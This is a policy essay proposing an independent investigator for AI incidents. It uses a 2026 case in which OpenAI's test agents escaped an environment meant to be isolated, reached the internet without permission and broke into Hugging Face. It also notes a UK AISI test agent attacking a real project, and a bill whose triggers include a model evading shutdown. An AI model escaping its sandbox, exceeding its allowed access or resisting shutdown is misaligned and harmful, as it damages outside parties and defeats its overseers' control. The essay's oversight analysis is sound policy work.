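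The duty to investigate has to be narrow enough for a small staff to meet. Companies and governments disclosed at least seven incidents in 2026 in which agents attacked or entered outside systems: OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, four at Anthropic, at least one at Meta, and the UK AISI test. Three teams of four could finish perhaps six investigations a year, so the board would need to combine related cases, as the CSB did with two releases at plants under one owner. Treating Anthropic's four incidents as one investigation would reduce the total to four and leave room for two cases of the board's own choosing. The board would still have too many cases if many of the 80 losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI reached outside systems.

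### Finding a home for it

An AI office inside the NTSB would share its laboratory, lawyers and good reputation in Congress, but also its weaker legal defence against the dismissal of members. A new free-standing board would have a stronger legal argument but worse funding prospects. Judging by the past decade, funding is the larger danger, since the CSB's troubles have come mostly from budget problems and vacancies.

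Britain would need a different arrangement. UK AISI sits in a government department, and one of its tests reached real people in July 2026. An investigator in the same department would have had to examine a colleague's work. It would be safer to put the investigator in the Department for Transport, as a fourth branch beside the rail, marine and air investigators. The transport department has no AI laboratory to protect, though it has cut its investigators' budgets before.

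### The proposals in Washington

Most American proposals since the Hugging Face breach would require developers to report incidents, submit models for testing or build in ways to shut models down. Few would assign anyone to investigate why an incident happened.

Senator Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 would create an AI Safety Board, which would be a regulator despite a name that resembles the NTSB's. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes a body within the Commerce Department that would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would give it access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. According to Belmore (2026),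 in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, Warner tried on 29 September to get the bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, which any one senator can prevent. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected.

An AI investigator needs a regulator to send recommendations to, so Warner's board would fill a gap. But the board should not also be the investigator, because if a developer followed the board's standards and its agents still escaped, the board would have to judge whether its own standards were at fault. Access before release would not catch every danger, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

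Cruz argued that the bill gave too much authority to the new board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". A body that can only investigate and recommend should trouble him less. If lawmakers also let it order a short emergency stop, making the stop lapse unless a judge approved it would partly address his objection.

The other half of the structure is in a separate bill, proposed by a bipartisan group in November, that would create a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A statute would make this board harder to abolish than the Cyber Safety Review Board, but to avoid that board's other weaknesses it would also need subpoena power and full-time members who do not work for rivals of the company under review. Its double remit is also a risk. The bill came amid a series of technology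 outages, and a board that handled outages, cyberattacks and AI could easily spend most of its time on the first two.

GovAI comes closest to the specification on what to report and investigate. Besides near misses, its seven recommendations cover incidents during training, testing and a company's internal use of a model. They call for independent investigations of incidents and near misses that are serious enough. Developers would have to plan how to fix failures, somebody would check that they had done so, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry. But none of the recommendations names a body to investigate. That matters because OpenAI could call the outside review it commissioned independent, although it agreed the review's limits with the reviewers.

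The White House has relied on the companies to manage safety. On the day of Cruz's objection, President Trump and the technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and leaves open whether to turn the commitments into law. The task force's disclosure process came later, and the official designing it works for the Department of War, which buys and uses AI.

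The October guidance is stronger on evidence. It asks developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, reconstruct what the agents did, look for root causes, and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. An investigator would want all of this, but the guidance leaves the investigation to the developer, who can decline to do it.

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 | What it would provide | What it needs to meet the specification |
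|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber and AI review board bill | Before Congress | A review board that only Congress could abolish | Subpoena power and full-time members, both missing from the earlier Cyber Safety Review Board, and a protected share of its time for AI |
| AI Safety Board bill (Warner) | Blocked in the Senate on 29 September | A regulator with binding standards, early access to models and compulsory incident reports | A separate investigator, and a faster deadline than 30 days for ordinary incidents |
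| GovAI's seven recommendations | Published on 18 September | Wide reporting, records, safe harbours, independent investigation and follow-up of fixes | A named body with a budget, an appointments process and a way to escalate refusals |
| White House disclosure process | Under design | Immediate disclosure to federal officials, with voluntary guidance on evidence and logs | Legal force, an investigator outside the task force, and published findings |

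Several other bills would each supply one part of the design. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would require incident reports and the technical means to slow or shut down a model (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). A page from Lieu's office lists events that would trigger it, including ten deaths, $100 million in economic damage, and a model trying to evade an order to shut down. The death and damage thresholds are far below California's. According to Lieu's office, the bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue and carry fines of up to $20 million a day. It would therefore miss testers such as UK AISI and small firms running agents. Fines that large would give companies a strong reason to report incidents, but an equally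 strong reason to have lawyers write the reports.

The bill Warner introduced in July would have made testing compulsory and incident reporting voluntary, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026), but by September he wanted compulsory reports. Another House bill would make rogue agents easier to trace. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, from Rep. Gottheimer's office, describes standards that NIST would write for tracking agents and verifying who built and operates each one. Those standards would partly meet GovAI's recommendation on attribution.

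The greatest risk to an investigator is a federal law that removes the states' reporting duties without creating a better one, because the investigator would then start with fewer reports than it could get now. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Cruz also wants federal standards to deal with what he calls a patchwork of state laws. One national rule would still be simpler for everybody, and California's threshold was too high to cover the Hugging Face breach.

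None of this looks close to passing. Senate negotiations had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI safety caucus and promised bipartisan legislation on responding quickly to AI security incidents (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The caucus may be the group most likely to take up a proposal for an investigator with no power to regulate.

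### The Hugging Face breach, replayed

The left-hand columns of the table show the real events. The right-hand column shows what the specification would have required if it had been law in May 2026, with the board staffed and working. Dates after the start of December 2026 are projections.

| Date | What happened | What the specification would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Late May 2026 | An OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. | A report within 72 hours. The board asks for the logs and orders OpenAI to keep them. |
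| 5 July | Staff handled a related security incident without seeing its significance. | Another report, to people who have already read the one from May. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it. | Hugging Face reports as a victim. The board opens an investigation and asks every frontier developer to check its own agents and keep its records. |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI's alarm went off. The company made the connection on 20 July and went public the next day. | OpenAI reports by 23 July. Investigators have access by 27 July. |
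| 10 August | A California official said that the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold. | No dispute, since the agents had plainly entered somebody else's servers. |
| 19 August | Nothing | A first factual account, 30 days after OpenAI made the connection, with any urgent advice. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside researchers published their reports. | The board treats both reports as evidence and continues. |
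| September–November | California served a subpoena and then sued. | The state can obtain the original logs, but not the board's interviews. |
| 20 January 2027 | | Final report, six months after OpenAI made the connection. |
| 19 February 2027 | | Replies due from every recipient. |
| 21 March 2027 | | The board publishes its grades for the replies. |
| 20 May 2027 | | Last day for a hearing on any refusal the board escalates. |

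The specification might have done the most good with the report in May, but its effect there is also the hardest to predict. Nobody had been harmed, and boards take no further action on most reports. An official who read that agents had posted messages to each other might have filed the report and done nothing more. The unauthorised internet access should have stood out more, because it meant that the supposedly isolated test environment was not isolated. Even if the board had done nothing in May, the report of 5 July would have reached an incident desk that could have connected the two, which OpenAI's own staff did not do.

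The request of 16 July would have taken almost no effort. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it before OpenAI knew that the agent was its own. Since only a handful of companies train frontier models, the board could have written to all of them that day. OpenAI might then have searched three days before its alarm went off. It might also have replied that it had found nothing, but a formal question on record would have made a careless search embarrassing later.

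A board's access would have broadened the inquiry more than deepened it. The METR and Redwood researchers explained the agents' behaviour in detail, but the limits on their review excluded how OpenAI detected and handled the breach. A board would have started its chronology in May and continued until OpenAI had told the last affected organisation. It would have interviewed the team that saw the message board and asked who received their warning. It would also have had a complete list of the incidents that California says OpenAI refused to describe in full, or at least of those serious enough to report.

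The board does less well in the replay on urgent advice. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, UK AISI discovered that an agent in one of its tests had attacked a real software project. To prevent that, advice to cut test machines off from the internet would have had to arrive within days of the announcement. The board's first account was not due until 19 August. The NTSB took 37 days to issue urgent advice after the collision near Washington, and at that pace the board's advice would have come out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. A warning alone might not have been enough, since UK AISI's staff could have read about the breach in the news and still left the connection open. The board would have had a better chance if it had sent a one-page notice to every laboratory running such tests, asking each to confirm by a set date whether its machines could reach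 the internet. It could have sent the notice by 24 July, using only facts that OpenAI had already published.

The final report would have been slower than the voluntary ones. The board would still be working in December 2026, while the public has had a 91-page analysis since August. The six-month estimate is also optimistic, because it assumes that each team finishes two cases a year, and none of the four boards reliably works that fast. At RAIB's average of 11.7 months, the report would appear in July 2027 and any hearing would follow in the autumn. Until then, the public would have to rely heavily on the board's first factual account, and OpenAI would probably have published its own findings anyway.

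The report's recommendations are guesswork until somebody investigates, but the known facts suggest the form they might take. The board could ask OpenAI to send every alert about an agent leaving its test environment to one named team with the authority to stop the test. Outsiders could check this with a drill. The board could also write separately to each of the other developers, asking them to do the same. If OpenAI replied that it had already built something better, the board could rerun the incident with the new controls in place before grading the reply. If a developer refused without good reason, the board could only make its chief executive explain the refusal at a public hearing, because there is currently no federal AI regulator to force the developer to comply.

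California's lawsuit would have proceeded much as it has. The attorney general could not have quoted the board's report, and OpenAI's lawyers would still have wanted to say as little as possible. The comply-first rule would have mattered most at this point, because by November the company faced both a regulator's subpoena and a court case.

### Objections to a new body

Explaining an incident is a different job from punishing a company, though some critics would say the work already belongs to existing agencies. CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reports that House Republicans complain the federal government is not enforcing existing laws, while Democrats plan investigations of AI companies and new rules. If the aim is punishment, the Republicans have a point, since California is suing OpenAI under ordinary consumer protection and nuisance law.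 CISA and other cybersecurity agencies mainly study how an intruder got in and how the victim can keep the next one out. The October guidance treats control incidents separately because the AI system is the source of the trouble, not the target. An inquiry centred on Hugging Face's defences would not have covered why a warning inside OpenAI led to no action.

Sector agencies have a stronger claim. HSSIB understands hospitals better than an AI investigator would and is already examining software that drafts clinical notes, so it should lead when an AI tool misleads a doctor. The NTSB should lead when an autopilot fails. The AI office should lend those investigators its laboratory and staff, and lead only when an incident belongs to no sector, as with the agents at Hugging Face. Housing the office inside an existing board would also avoid much of the duplication that critics dislike.

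Secrecy is a harder problem, because an investigator would handle model weights, unpublished security flaws and perhaps classified work, and a store of such material would attract spies. Much of the risk disappears if the evidence stays on the developer's premises. Investigators could run the model there and record a digital fingerprint of each log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. UK AISI and Anthropic did something similar by limiting who could read the unredacted transcripts. A report can also leave out the details of a security flaw until the software's owner has fixed it.

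Military uses of AI need more than this. Sweden's SHK investigates accidents in the armed forces, so a civilian board can do such work with cleared staff and some unpublished findings. But a government could still classify a report because it was embarrassing. The law should at least require the board to publish the number of findings it has withheld and tell a legislative committee what they are. The committee could then object, but this protection is weak when the same party controls the government and the committee.

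The board would have to compete with AI developers for experts, and the design only partly solves this problem. The board would need only about 20 investigators and laboratory staff. The outside report on Hugging Face took three researchers, which suggests that a team of four could handle a case if it had the right people. Research groups and government laboratories already employ some suitable experts. Conflicts of interest are harder to resolve. The board could bar staff from investigating a former employer for two years and from owning shares in AI companies, but it would lose some good applicants.

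AI models could do some of the reading, as they did when Anthropic searched its own transcripts. The board should then use models from a developer that is not under investigation, and have people check a sample of what the models rejected. UK AISI used an Anthropic model to classify the behaviour of other Anthropic models, and a company's opponents would attack that shortcut in any contested case.

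Developers can replace a model two or three times before the board finishes a report on it, but some findings can still apply to the newer models. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's known failings were an environment that was meant to be isolated but was not, a warning that did not reach the right people, and an alarm that came after the victim's own. None of these depends on which model the agents used. Delay is a bigger problem for recommendations about a model's training, because the developer may have changed its methods before the investigators understood the old ones. For those recommendations, a rerun on the current model would be more useful than a longer report on the retired one.

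Agents also cross borders more easily than ships. A developer may train a model in one country, a customer may run it from another, and the victim may be in a third. Shipping handles a similar problem by letting the country where a ship is registered lead the inquiry into an accident in foreign waters. The MAIB encouraged such countries to do so when it had too many cases. For AI, the country where the operator ran the agent could lead, while investigators from the victim's country could question witnesses and comment on the draft. The EU's AI Office, which already receives reports, could join when a model is on sale in Europe.

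This depends on governments that are willing to cooperate and have an investigator to send. Neither is certain for China, whose companies make some of the most capable downloadable models. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, its developer may have no logs to hand over, and the person's identity may be unknown. A board could still collect evidence from the victim and publish a warning about the method of attack. In such cases, rules on identifying agents would help an investigator more than a subpoena it could not serve.
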